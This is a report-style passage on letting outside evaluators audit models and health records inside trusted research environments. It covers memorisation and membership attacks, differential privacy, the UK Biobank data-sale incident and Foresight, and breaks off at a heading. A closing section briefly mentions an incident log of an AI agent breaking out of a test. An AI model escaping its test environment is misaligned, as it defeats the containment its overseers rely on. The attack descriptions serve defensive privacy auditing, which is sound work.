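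An attacker who has 500 tokens of someone's record already knows a lot about that person. This partly explains why Li and colleagues found so much more than Lehman and colleagues, who mostly gave their models only a name. A registry should therefore test a model with different amounts of starting information, because an insurer or hospital employee may have much more of a record than a stranger.

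Stopping training early would not have solved the problem. In a related medical model, memorisation had increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Continuing to the tenth pass made the model less accurate and raised memorisation further, from 7.5% to 11.6%. A developer who stops at the most accurate version therefore avoids the worst memorisation, but not all of it.

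Li and colleagues deliberately left identifying details in the training records. Removing them would help, but automatic tools miss some. When they read 200 responses that overlapped with the original records, Li and colleagues found 30 identifying details that their detection tool had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including histories of drug or alcohol use and facts about patients' families.

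Membership attacks on clinical language models have had smaller effects. Nemecek and Yun (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, found limited but measurable leakage from Llemr, a model that answers questions about patient records. They describe the work as preliminary.

### Models trained on coded records

The registry mainly holds coded events such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. Models trained on coded events seem to leak less than those trained on notes, at least at the sizes researchers have tested.

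Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on EHRMamba2, which generates a patient's likely future from past events. They trained it on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of Boston hospital records. For each patient, they generated many possible futures and flagged the patient if a sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them. They flagged no patients when they gave the model only demographic information, but flagged 202 for mental health conditions when they gave it the first 50 codes in each record. About 72% of those 202 flags were correct.

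Many correct predictions were ordinary medical inference. For example, the model predicted HIV from a low count of a type of immune cell, which is a common sign of the disease. The researchers were more suspicious when it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little except falls. But heavy drinking is known to cause falls, so even this case doesn't establish that the model remembered the patient.

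The researchers investigated such cases by changing the patient's age and repeating the prediction. If a diagnosis disappears after a tiny change in age, the model may have tied it to one person. In the two cases they describe in detail, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests that the model learned a general pattern. They also ran a membership attack on 10,000 samples and found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data.

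The researchers also tested the model on patients with diagnoses that appeared only once. Two of the rare codes, for dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, led the model to predict sensitive conditions, but those codes already strongly implied the conditions. Patients over 85 made up about 5% of the collection, and the researchers recommend testing them separately because they are easier to identify if something leaks.

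In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) used random labels to separate memory from medical inference. They added a random label, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 patients' records and trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on them. Such planted information is called a canary. No illness or prescription can predict a random label, so a model that predicts the labels better than chance must have learned something about individual patients.

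| Model | Patients in the training data | Patients the model had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Best version | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Final version | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Deliberately overfitted on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The scores again run from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect. The best version had memorised a little, but not enough to recover most people's labels reliably. The overfitted model is a positive control, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

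The same researchers looked for leaks of real information in a model trained without the labels. They gave the model just enough of a patient's record to be unique to that patient, then checked whether it generated a diagnosis of depression. The best version did so in 16.4% of attempts for patients with depression in the training data and 16.8% for similar patients outside it. The similar rates are encouraging, but Stibbe and colleagues caution that the short prompts contained few medical clues and that the diagnosis could come too late in the record for the test to reach it.

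A vendor who retrains a small risk score on coded data therefore probably creates much less risk than one who fine-tunes a large language model on notes. The evidence is still narrow. Both coded-record studies used data from the same American hospital, whereas the invented registry follows a whole population for years. Li and colleagues found that memorisation increases with model size, so results from a model with 49.5 million parameters don't show that one with billions would be safe.

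### The checks before release

In the UK, the GRAIMATTER project drew up DARE UK's 2022 recommendations after its researchers had interviewed staff at 20 trusted research environments and found that none had a mature process for checking trained models. Applied to the vendor's retrained model, the main steps would be:

1. The registry sets aside some records before training and never shows them to the vendor.
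2. The vendor describes the model's inputs and how it plans to train the model, and agrees with the registry on how much risk is acceptable.
3. After training, registry staff run the model on the set-aside records to confirm that it works as described.
4. They read the training code, check the file type and make sure that the model is much smaller than the training data.
5. They simulate membership and attribute attacks, comparing the training records with those they set aside.
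6. They release the model, send it back for changes, or refuse.

The size check can catch a vendor who has packed the entire dataset into the file, but it doesn't work for large models. A language model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 GB, far more than 10,000 typed hospital records would. The original model accounts for most of that space, so neither the file's size nor a quick look at the weights would reveal what fine-tuning added.

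SACRO-ML is free software that runs several of these checks. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts. The first warns researchers about risky settings before they train a model. A decision tree, for instance, sorts patients into ever smaller groups and predicts from the outcomes in each group. The default settings in a widely used version allow a group of one patient. The registry can set a higher minimum in a file that researchers can't change, and the software detects when they change a setting without retraining the model.

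The second part attacks the finished model. One membership attack trains other models with and without a given record, then checks which set the target model resembles more. Another estimates the worst case by using knowledge of exactly which records were in the training data, which a real attacker wouldn't normally have. For attribute inference, the software tries to work out patients' missing details and compares its success rate for patients in the training data with its rate for unseen patients. If it succeeds for 6% of the first group and 4% of the second, the ratio is 1.5. Any ratio above 1 suggests that the model reveals more than general patterns.

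Smith and colleagues stress that average scores can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack reveals everything about 100 people in a registry of a million and guesses at random about everyone else. Its average score would be almost exactly the 0.5 expected from random guessing, even though 100 people had lost their privacy. The registry should look at the attack's most confident guesses and at its results for small groups.

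The newer RELEASE-AI framework also covers the work before and after these technical checks. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) divide a project into design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. They assign each of 28 recommendations to a role, such as the researcher or the environment's operator, and rank it as something that person must, should or could do. They also sort projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm it could do, so a two-number recalibration would need less scrutiny than a language model trained on psychiatric notes.

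Staff need to know what kind of model they have before they can choose the right checks. *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) classifies models by what they produce instead of by the algorithm that trained them. For models that store records, it recommends either anonymising the training data or giving only trusted users controlled access to the model. For some other kinds of model, staff can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks.

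The East of England's secure data environment tried these methods in a 14-month project called VISTA. The project also produced a risk assessment toolkit for staff to use from a researcher's first application through training to the final checks. Under the procedure Eastern England SDE (2026) published in March, researchers must document the model's purpose and training before they ask to export it. Output checkers then use the SACRO-ML results to decide whether to release the model, request changes or refuse.

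DARE UK reported that SACRO-ML's assessments in the trial took a long time, were complicated to set up and gave users little idea of their progress. Attacks that train many comparison models are hard to run quickly. Stibbe and colleagues trained their model for four days, so training 64 comparison models of the same size on the same equipment would take 256 days.

According to DARE UK's *VISTA*, the project "safely trained and exported outputs from AI and machine learning models". A model's outputs are much easier to export safely than the model itself, so this is weak evidence that the checks are ready for large models.

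### Training with differential privacy

The registry could also require the vendor to limit memorisation during training, for example by using differential privacy. This sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change a result, whether the result is a published table or a model's weights.

In ordinary training, the program takes a batch of records and calculates how the weights should change to predict each one better. It then moves the weights by the average of those changes. The private version first shrinks any patient's contribution that exceeds a fixed length $C$, then adds random noise. For a batch of $B$ patients, the change is based on

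$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + z\right),$$

where $g_i$ is patient $i$'s contribution and $z$ is noise whose standard deviation is $\sigma C$ for each weight. The limit prevents an unusual patient from having a large effect, and the noise hides what remains. The program keeps a running total of the privacy loss from all the batches.

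The resulting $\varepsilon$ limits every membership attack, including those nobody has invented yet. The share of members an attack catches can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false alarm rate, apart from a tiny allowance for failure that this method normally needs. With 0.1% false alarms, an attack could catch at most 0.16% of members at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 0.74% at $\varepsilon = 2$. The attack in the earlier example caught 5%, which would be impossible if $\varepsilon$ were below about 3.9. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the calculated limit is above 100%, so the guarantee doesn't rule out an attack that catches every member at that false alarm rate.

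Stronger protection makes the model less accurate, especially for rare patients. Suppose the vendor trains on a million people in batches of 1,000, with $\sigma = 1$. In one pass through the data, 20 people with a rare disease can together move a weight by at most $20C$, before division by batch size. The noise from the 1,000 batches adds up to a standard deviation of about $32C$, so it could easily drown out anything the model might learn from those patients. The 20,000 people in the 2% ethnic group have far more influence, but the model may still learn less about unusual patients among them.

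An evaluator would have to repeat the fairness audit on the privately trained model, because a small drop in overall accuracy could hide a large one for a small group. The registry should also make sure the guarantee covers each patient, not only each record. If $\varepsilon$ applies to a single hospital stay, the total for someone with ten stays could be ten times as high.

As DARE UK recommends, registry staff should choose the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of noise. A vendor who knew the seed might be able to reproduce the noise and subtract it.

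### What a passed attack test leaves open

A simulated attack can prove that a model leaks, but not that it is safe. Smith and colleagues point out that the environment's staff can't control which new attacks people try after the model has left. A registry can correct a website or withdraw a faulty table, but it can't recall every copy of a model.

Small tests can also miss rare leaks, just as planting a few faulty tables gives only a rough idea of how often output checkers miss faults. If staff test 300 random patients and recover nothing, about 10,000 of the registry's million adults could still be exposed. A test that recovers nothing from a deliberately overfitted model is even less informative, because it would probably miss strong memorisation in the real model too.

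In workshops run by Dementias Platform UK, which hosts data for dementia research, data owners said that attack simulations would give them enough assurance to release a model. Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues also found, in *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI*, that data owners felt they lacked the expertise to assess AI projects and relied on the staff of the environment hosting the data. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that the simulations are sufficient. A registry should treat a failed simulation as a reason to refuse release, but it should require further evidence before releasing a model that passes.

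### Whether models should leave at all

Some data holders don't let any model leave. UK LLC, for example, applies this rule whatever the model's type or intended use. The rule is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on tests that might miss something, but it prevents hospitals from using a helpful model directly. It also isn't clear whether the rule would stop a vendor from taking out a recalibration that consists of only two numbers.

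The campaign group medConfidential argues that researchers should publish what they learned and not take the model out. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) contrasts a large model that may contain patient data with a finding that a drug helps certain patients more than others, which other doctors can examine and challenge. The argument is persuasive for research that aims to explain something, and for audits, since the evaluator needs to publish only the error rates. It is weaker for a risk score, whose benefit comes from calculating a new prediction for each patient.

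Developers who want doctors to use their models therefore need some form of outside access. The registry or another trusted organisation could host the model and answer queries. DARE UK accepts either this or release after checks on the model, and suggests combining the two for very sensitive data. It found no known data breach from a trained model in a 2022 literature search, though it attributed this to how new the technology was.

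Hotchkiss and colleagues prefer to keep models inside the environment wherever possible. Other researchers could apply to use a model there, and secure connections between environments would allow further training on outside data. For use in clinics, the environment could host the model and return predictions. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson (2025) report in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* that Dementias Platform UK has since put its risk assessment into practice and developed this kind of hosting and connection.

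The public may also prefer this. In a small workshop Hotchkiss and colleagues ran, 82% of participants were happy for researchers to use their data for AI inside a trusted research environment, but only 12% were happy for them to do so outside one. The participants had just heard talks on the subject, so their views may not represent wider opinion.

A limit of 100 queries a day would not stop an attacker from working out which of five weight categories and four blood pressure levels fit a patient, because trying every combination takes only 20 queries. The same limit would block the health authority, which needs a million scores every time it updates its list. It would be better to accept queries only from the authority's own system, allow one score per patient for each update, and round the scores. A limit built into software that the vendor distributes is less secure, because users who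 have the whole program can remove the limit.

Hosting also has a drawback. If doctors depend on the scores, the registry has to keep the service running and fix it when it fails, which is a different job from supervising research. In the invented audit, the vendor should first try a simple recalibration and take away only the checked coefficients. If that doesn't correct the errors, the registry could let the vendor retrain the model but keep the retrained model on a hosted service. Releasing a fully retrained model would make sense only if the vendor had trained it with a meaningful privacy guarantee, it had passed strong attack tests, and it still worked well for small groups.

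### Auditing a model for memorised patients

An evaluator can also use the environment to check whether someone else's model has memorised patients. This reverses the invented audit, because the patients' records are now the secret the model might reveal. The evaluator has a great advantage over an outside attacker because they can learn from the registry exactly whose records the developer used.

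Ideally, the evaluator becomes involved before training starts. The registry could hold back a random 5% of adults (50,000 people, including about 1,000 from the 2% ethnic group). It could also give everyone a random A or B label, as Stibbe and colleagues did. After training, the evaluator would compare how often the model recovered the labels of people in the training data with how often it did so for the people held back.

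Random labels make the test much more precise because every patient has one. In the test for depression, which had 300 patients in each group, the 95% interval for the best version ran from −2.6 to 1.6 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a small leak. With random labels for all 228,508 patients, the score of 0.549 had a margin of 0.002 either way. But random labels measure how much the model can retain about a patient in general, so the evaluator still has to test whether it reveals real diagnoses, using both short and long extracts from the records.

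If the developer has already trained the model without labels or held-back patients, the comparison is harder. The evaluator could use people who joined the registry later, but they may differ in age or have newer prescriptions. The model might predict them less well for ordinary medical reasons, and the gap would look like memorisation. As a second check, the evaluator could change a patient's age or another personal detail, as Tonekaboni and colleagues did, which doesn't require an outside group.

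The evaluator should report results separately for patients over 85, small ethnic groups and people with rare diagnoses. It should also include the result from a deliberately overfitted model, so readers can judge how sensitive the test was. Any list of patients whose records the model revealed must stay inside the environment, and so must any successful prompts that contain real medical histories. The developer can still receive a description of the weakness and fix it by retraining the model there.

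## What the registries' record shows

Supervised access can fail even where the rules look sound. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese website offered the health records of UK Biobank's volunteers. UK Biobank had lost control of what left its platform. In another British case, researchers trained a model called Foresight on NHS records of 57 million people. Those records apparently stayed where they belonged, but it is doubtful whether the researchers had permission to train a model on them.

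### Twelve years of downloads

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012. Approved institutions signed a contract called a Material Transfer Agreement, downloaded pseudonymised records and analysed them on their own computers (UK Biobank, 2026). They promised to keep the records secure, share them with nobody, and delete them when the project ended, usually after three years. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received records this way.

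UK Biobank built its online Research Analysis Platform in 2020 because whole genome sequences were too large to download. It opened the platform to all its researchers in 2021 but let them continue downloading most other data until 2024. That May, it decided to keep all data on the platform, with a few exceptions, and by August it had blocked data file downloads from thousands of existing workspaces.

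The block covered only the files that UK Biobank supplied. Researchers could still download files they had created, because they needed to take out their results. Somebody could therefore open a table of participants' records, change it, save it as a new file and download it as a "result". UK Biobank's rules and training forbade this, but nobody checked files before researchers downloaded them. Researchers could presumably download trained models in the same way, since these are also files they created. The oversight committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce participants' records.

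UK Biobank said that it followed the Five Safes. For safe settings it relied on the security terms in its contracts, and for safe outputs it reviewed researchers' publications, a check that would miss a stolen table because the table wouldn't appear in a journal article. Jefferson and Smith conclude that UK Biobank relied more on contracts than on technical controls, and that its output checks lagged behind best practice.

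UK Biobank knew that the platform lacked output checks. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government not to put family doctors' records on the platform until it had them, but hospital diagnoses stayed there without these checks. In March 2026, a month before the listings came to light, medConfidential pointed out in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking, and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

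UK Biobank defends itself by pointing to its size, having estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 staff. That is a good reason to automate the full check, but it only weakly supports having no check at all. In his first message to participants after the incident, the chief executive, Collins, announced a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports, both of which UK Biobank could have introduced much earlier.

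A size limit would have only partly solved the problem. At 100 characters per person, a table of 500,000 people takes up 50 MB. With a limit of 1 MB per file, a thief could still have taken everyone's records in 50 files, but whoever was monitoring the exports could have seen those files leave.

### Three listings and an anonymous tip

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

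The listing in the original tip advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots, and traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data. Tongji Hospital gave a similar explanation for another listing, saying that a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

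Nobody has fully explained the remaining listing. It included a screenshot of participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But when the hospital's lead researcher obtained the dataset from the seller, UK Biobank found that it matched a project at a hospital in Shanghai. The three listings therefore contained data from at least four projects.

UK Biobank believes that in all three cases somebody altered the records and then exported them from the platform. Its oversight committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on the hospitals' accounts and could do little to verify them. The Xiangya project had also downloaded data in earlier years, so the platform was not the only possible source.

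UK Biobank could at least trace the data, because it knew which project had received a given set of participant codes. The registry in the invented audit should also give the evaluator's file its own set of codes. These would help the registry identify whose copy had leaked and clear an evaluator who was not responsible, though they wouldn't prevent a leak.

UK Biobank also says it believes nobody bought data from these listings. This is hard to establish because Xianyu carries only the advertisements, and sellers deliver the data by other means, such as online storage. During the investigation, the Beijing researcher and a contractor working for UK Biobank each obtained participants' data from a seller, so at least two sellers were able to deliver it.

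The European's *UK Biobank and the great British data gamble* reports that the data included month and year of birth, the assessment centre and the dates of attendance. Relatives and colleagues may know all of these. If 500 people attended a centre on a given day and their birth dates were spread evenly over 30 years, about half would be the only attendee of their sex born in their month and year.

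### Copies that UK Biobank no longer controls

Output checks on the platform cannot protect files that institutions have already downloaded. UK Biobank estimates that it allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before the 2024 change. About 700 institutions with expired contracts have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. About 200 others are exempt from the download ban, most until the end of 2026. About 1,200 projects that had downloaded data were still running in April 2026, and the last should end by April 2027.

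The accidental leaks that the Guardian reported in March also came from these copies. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code. If the code and the records are in the same folder, a researcher can upload both to GitHub by mistake. UK Biobank searches GitHub and similar sites for such files, but somebody may copy one first. An evaluator who publishes test code could make the same mistake, but only if the records have been on the evaluator's own computer.

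UK Biobank has since hired the consultancy KPMG and the standards company BSI to collect evidence of deletion from about 1,000 institutions. According to its *Data deletion Inspections* (2026), UK Biobank awarded the contracts without competitive tendering because of extreme urgency. Inspectors can find a copy that someone forgot to delete, but they can't prove that nobody kept one on a private drive.

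medConfidential (2026) goes further and says of the data that "it has all leaked". The genome sequences have never been available for download, so "all" is probably too strong. But for the tables of diagnoses and questionnaire answers, UK Biobank can't show that medConfidential is wrong. It would be prudent to assume that a copy of many of these records exists outside its control.

### The shutdown and the nine recommendations

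UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, shortly before a minister announced the incident in Parliament. It stopped analyses that were still running and emailed 28,582 researchers, telling them to expect access again in early May. Some later said they might miss deadlines for theses and funded projects.

Participants also heard the news late. Emails went out between 28 April and 1 May, and letters took until 7 May. People who had already learned of the incident from the media were particularly unhappy. By 22 May, out of about 425,000 people whom UK Biobank could contact, 276 had asked to withdraw and 158 had confirmed it. Earlier news reports about Chinese researchers using the data had led to 166 withdrawals, about the same number as the sale listings. The small number of withdrawals is only weak evidence that participants were satisfied, because some may have been unhappy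 but still wanted to support medical research.

The oversight committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank's board accepted them all:

1. Tell the board about serious incidents within 24 hours.
2. Prepare to contact every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an external review of the security of UK Biobank's systems.
4. Review how UK Biobank approves and supervises researchers, including its penalties.
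5. Set up an internal security team that actively looks for misuse and leaked data.
6. Have researchers delete downloaded data, and audit the deletions according to risk.
7. Prevent researchers from taking participants' records off the platform, at first with manual checks.
8. Commission research into re-identification, including by new AI models.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board will accept.

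The committee was not very independent. UK Biobank's summary of the findings (2026) lists the members as three UK Biobank trustees, two external members of the organisation's information governance committee and an outside cybersecurity expert. UK Biobank's general counsel acted as secretary. The committee still criticised the organisation openly, for example for informing the board too slowly.

Jefferson and Smith want independent accreditation for all of the UK's secure environments for health data. Scotland already accredits its own, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits environments for other kinds of data. In July, the government published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which sets out how organisations should give approved users access to genetic data. The Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reports that this guidance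 is based on the Five Safes. UK Biobank said it had followed the Five Safes too, so an evaluator should ask to see the actual controls.

### Reopening in stages

The reopening took much longer than UK Biobank had expected.

| Date in 2026 | Plan or progress |
|---|---|
| 23 April | Access to return in early May, and automated output checks around the end of the year |
| June | No reopening without output checks, which would probably be manual at first |
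| Summer | Reopening in stages from September, with no downloads at first |
| 22 October | An independent security firm has cleared the platform, but UK Biobank still needs other approvals |
| 26 November | The University of Manchester tells its researchers that the dataset is reopening |

Collins (2026) set out the summer plan in *UKB-RAP*. Researchers would first be able to analyse data but not download any results. Later in 2026, UK Biobank would start checking outputs manually, with limited capacity, and it hoped to automate the checks by early 2027. Institutions would regain access only after completing their training, annual reports and data deletion. UK Biobank would extend every project by six months, and would penalise anyone who posted participants' data with their code.

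UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* added two other conditions. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to approve the reopening. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the experts had confirmed the platform's security by 22 October but the approvals were still pending.

The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they can take off the platform. None of these announcements shows that the manual check is already running, so its accuracy and speed remain unknown.

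According to UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner*, the automated system must stop records of individual participants from leaving and catch anything else that could identify someone. Software should recognise a table with 500,000 rows fairly easily, but differencing between harmless-looking summaries is much harder to catch.

Once UK Biobank's platform has output checks, they should stop a plain table of records from being exported, which seems to have been enough for these sellers. But a more skilful thief could still hide records inside ordinary-looking statistics or photograph the screen, so UK Biobank's oversight report is too optimistic in suggesting that the April incident "should no longer be possible" with the checks in place.

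The restrictions would also slow down an audit. As long as the platform allows no downloads, an evaluator could finish the analysis but be unable to export the results for publication. UK Biobank is also restricting uploads from untrusted sources, which is sensible but could delay the installation of a vendor's model.

### The dispute over Foresight

Foresight predicts a patient's future medical events from past ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment. Their slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), describe eight datasets covering 57 million people and about eight billion events. According to the slides, the data were available only for COVID-19 research, and the model and its predictions had to stay inside the environment.

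NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), one of the research centres behind an earlier version, announced the project that May. It said that the model and the records remained under strict NHS control, and hoped that predicting illness early would lead to more preventive care. An earlier poster, *Foresight-SDE*, lists demand forecasting, risk prediction and simulated clinical trials as possible uses, none of them limited to COVID-19.

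A restriction to COVID-19 research would mean very little if it allowed a general model on the grounds that researchers need one because a patient's other illnesses affect how dangerous the infection is. A defender of the project could make that argument, but it would justify almost any medical model.

According to medConfidential, the project has been on hold for breaking the rules. A 2026 preprint about Foresight contains no results, because the team hadn't asked the environment's staff to check any for release before the pause. medConfidential therefore wants to know what supported the team's public claims of success in 2025, which two government ministers praised. It argues that the team must produce checked results, admit that the press release had no basis, or admit that the team ignored the Five Safes.

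medConfidential is a campaign group and a strong critic of the project, and the report of the official investigation appears to be unpublished. Its three options are also a little too neat. Researchers can truthfully announce that they have trained a model on national records without releasing any results. They can't support a claim that it predicts well without releasing some, and on that point the criticism is fair.

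An evaluator could easily run into the same problem with permission. The Scottish study of emergency admissions took some of its ethnicity data from the COVID-19 vaccination programme. If the invented registry did the same, the evaluator would need to confirm that the vaccination records could be used for an audit, even if the permit clearly covered the hospital records. The evaluator should also avoid telling journalists or the health authority how well the model performed until the output checkers have approved the figures.

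### What "no known breach" is worth

Some supervised services, such as those at Statistics Denmark and the Office for National Statistics, have run at a large scale for years, which shows that outsiders can do useful work under supervision. To judge how safely they do it, an evaluator also needs to know how many breaches each service has found and how hard it looks for them.

UK Biobank had a contractor search the internet and the dark web for its data, and the company that runs the platform sent alerts about unusual downloads, but neither led UK Biobank to the listings. The committee's independent expert concluded that without the anonymous tip, UK Biobank might never have known about them.

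The importance of detection can be put into numbers. Suppose a service has $n$ projects, each with a probability $p$ of leaking data, and the service finds out about a share $d$ of all leaks. The probability that it knows of no leak is

$$(1-pd)^n \approx e^{-npd}.$$

If a service runs $n$ projects, each with a probability $p$ of leaking, and detects a fraction $d$ of leaks, its chance of a clean record falls to 5% when $npd = 3$. A service with a clean record can therefore be reasonably confident only that $p$ is below $3/(nd)$. With 800 projects and perfect detection, that limit is about 0.4%, or three leaks. If the service finds only one leak in ten, the limit rises to about 30 leaks.

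A clean record is also weak evidence that no leak has happened. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a registry has had a leak. If it would have noticed a leak 90% of the time, hearing that it knows of none should lower your estimate to about 9%. If it would have noticed only 10% of the time, your estimate should fall to about 47%.

The number of leaks at UK Biobank is probably higher than the number of listings, because a researcher who exported records only to work more conveniently at home would have had no reason to advertise them. UK Biobank has begun searching the platform's logs back to mid-2024, but it warns that the logs may be incomplete.

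A service with an airlock can keep a copy of every exported file and search the copies when it learns of a new way to get sensitive data past its checks. Its clean record is therefore better evidence of safety than that of a service that sends out data and relies on recipients' promises. It should still publish the number of breaches, how it discovered each one, and how many planted faults its checkers caught. A service that finds and reports five careless mistakes a year may be safer than one that reports none.

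Penalties are also weaker when breaches often go undetected. Statistics Denmark punishes deliberate breaches with a suspension of at least three months. If a data holder with that rule caught only one breach in ten, a three-month suspension would average about nine days per breach. UK Biobank's penalties were harsher. It banned Second Xiangya and Tongji and set out to close all projects there. It also banned Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital. It wrote to the Shanghai hospital whose project matched the seller's dataset, but its June report does not list that hospital among those banned. The UK's data protection regulator has also begun investigating whether someone outside UK Biobank committed a crime.

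Banning a whole institution gives it a strong reason to supervise its staff. But an evaluator who gets access through a university or hospital could lose that access because of a stranger's misconduct. Before choosing a host, the evaluator should ask about the host's other projects and whether it has confirmed all its past data deletions.

### Which of the Five Safes failed

Most of these failures could also affect an audit.

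| What went wrong | Which "safe" failed | Could it happen in an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered people used colleagues' accounts | People and settings | Yes, especially if a team shares logins to meet a deadline |
| Researchers exported altered records as results | Outputs | Yes, if nobody checks the files |
| Researchers posted records online with their code | Settings | Only if the evaluator has a copy of the records |
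| Institutions did not confirm deletion | Settings | Only if the evaluator has a copy of the records |
| A reporter found a volunteer's diagnoses from a few facts | Data | Yes, because audits need details about small groups |
| Foresight used COVID-19 research data for a general model | Projects, if medConfidential is right | Yes, because permits often do not mention audits |
| Foresight's team announced success without checked results | Outputs, if it relied on unreleased results | Yes, if a client wants early news |
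| UK Biobank did not notice the listings | None | Yes |

The last row has no match because the Five Safes aim to prevent harm, and none of them directly covers detecting when prevention has failed. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that oversight should continue after a data holder has approved access, and that institutions must be accountable for what the audit logs reveal. Periodic reviews are too slow to provide this oversight. The Health Research Authority explains in *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* that an ethics committee approved UK Biobank in April 2021 and was due to review it in April 2026. UK Biobank had asked for and received a six-month extension.

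The shutdown would have stopped an evaluator who had done nothing wrong. UK Biobank tells applicants in *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026) that they will have to apply again. If the registry in the invented audit closed for six months, doctors might keep relying on the model's scores, and the vendor might replace the model before the evaluator could finish.

The evaluator can prepare for a loss of outside access by giving the registry its scripts and table layouts before the first run. The contract could require registry staff to run the scripts if that happens, check the results and send out only the approved tables. The evaluator couldn't investigate anything unexpected, but the health authority would at least learn which groups the model performed poorly for.

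## Applying the arrangement to data held by AI companies

In the invented audit, the registry can release a bad result without harming itself, unless it belongs to the authority that bought the model. An AI company has more at stake because it owns the model under audit. It also holds the records of how the model behaved and normally decides what an outsider may take away. Its output checkers could withhold some tables to protect users and others to avoid embarrassment, and readers might not be able to tell which were which.

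Suppose an evaluator obtains 20 results from a company's records, and five of them are unfavourable. If the company releases the 15 favourable results and only two of the unfavourable ones, readers will see that 12% are unfavourable instead of 25%. If it also has to announce that it withheld three results, readers can at least work out that the true share is between 10% and 25%.

The registries' methods suit some company records better than others. User conversations, like doctors' notes, are full of personal details, but an evaluator mostly wants to know how often something happens, which a count can show. Counts also work for many questions about training sets, such as whether they contain instructions for making a weapon. The methods are much harder to apply to incident logs. A log of how an AI agent broke out of a test describes a single event, so there is nothing to average, and a minimum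 count of ten would remove everything.

### Querying recommender systems and a training set

The Christchurch Call is an alliance of governments and online companies, formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019 and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. In a project that ended in November 2023, it tested remote queries on recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show each user. According to the UK government's case study *OpenMined*, four outside researchers used PySyft to query logs at the video site Dailymotion and at LinkedIn. The first researcher compiled basic statistics from both companies for the others to build on.

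Beers and Toner describe one of the questions, which was whether Dailymotion's algorithm gave extra promotion to sexually suggestive videos. The company loaded a dataset that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. Dailymotion approved the researchers' code, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the data, the two sides could skip an extensive legal review.

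The pilot is good evidence that the method works technically, but weak evidence that it can uncover something a company wants to hide. Dailymotion could have refused the question, and suggestive videos are a less sensitive subject than the terrorist content that the Christchurch Call was set up to address. Data about videos can't show whether the algorithm led particular users from mild to extreme material. A company that wanted to answer fewer questions could also have set a small privacy budget.

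EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later worked with OpenMined to show that an outsider could query a training set. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but they included a non-public collection from the UK AI Safety Institute with many documents about three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. The evaluator submitted a program that ran a keyword search for the agents.

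| Search term | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

The search could therefore show that a training set contained this kind of material, but it would be much less reliable for showing that the set contained none. If the set contained only one relevant document about influenza, the search would miss it 43% of the time. With five, it would miss them all only about 1.5% of the time if the misses were independent. But many of the missed documents were about products and laboratory reagents, so the search could overlook a whole category.

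EleutherAI could calculate the error rates because the relevant documents were known in advance. An evaluator searching a company's real training set would not have that list and would first need to test its search on similar public data. EleutherAI also inspected the results before release and gave the evaluator only a summary. That caused no difficulty in a friendly demonstration, but a company under investigation would have a reason to write a flattering summary. EleutherAI acknowledges that evaluators also need better assurance that the program ran as specified and on the data the company promised.

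### Evaluators inside the companies

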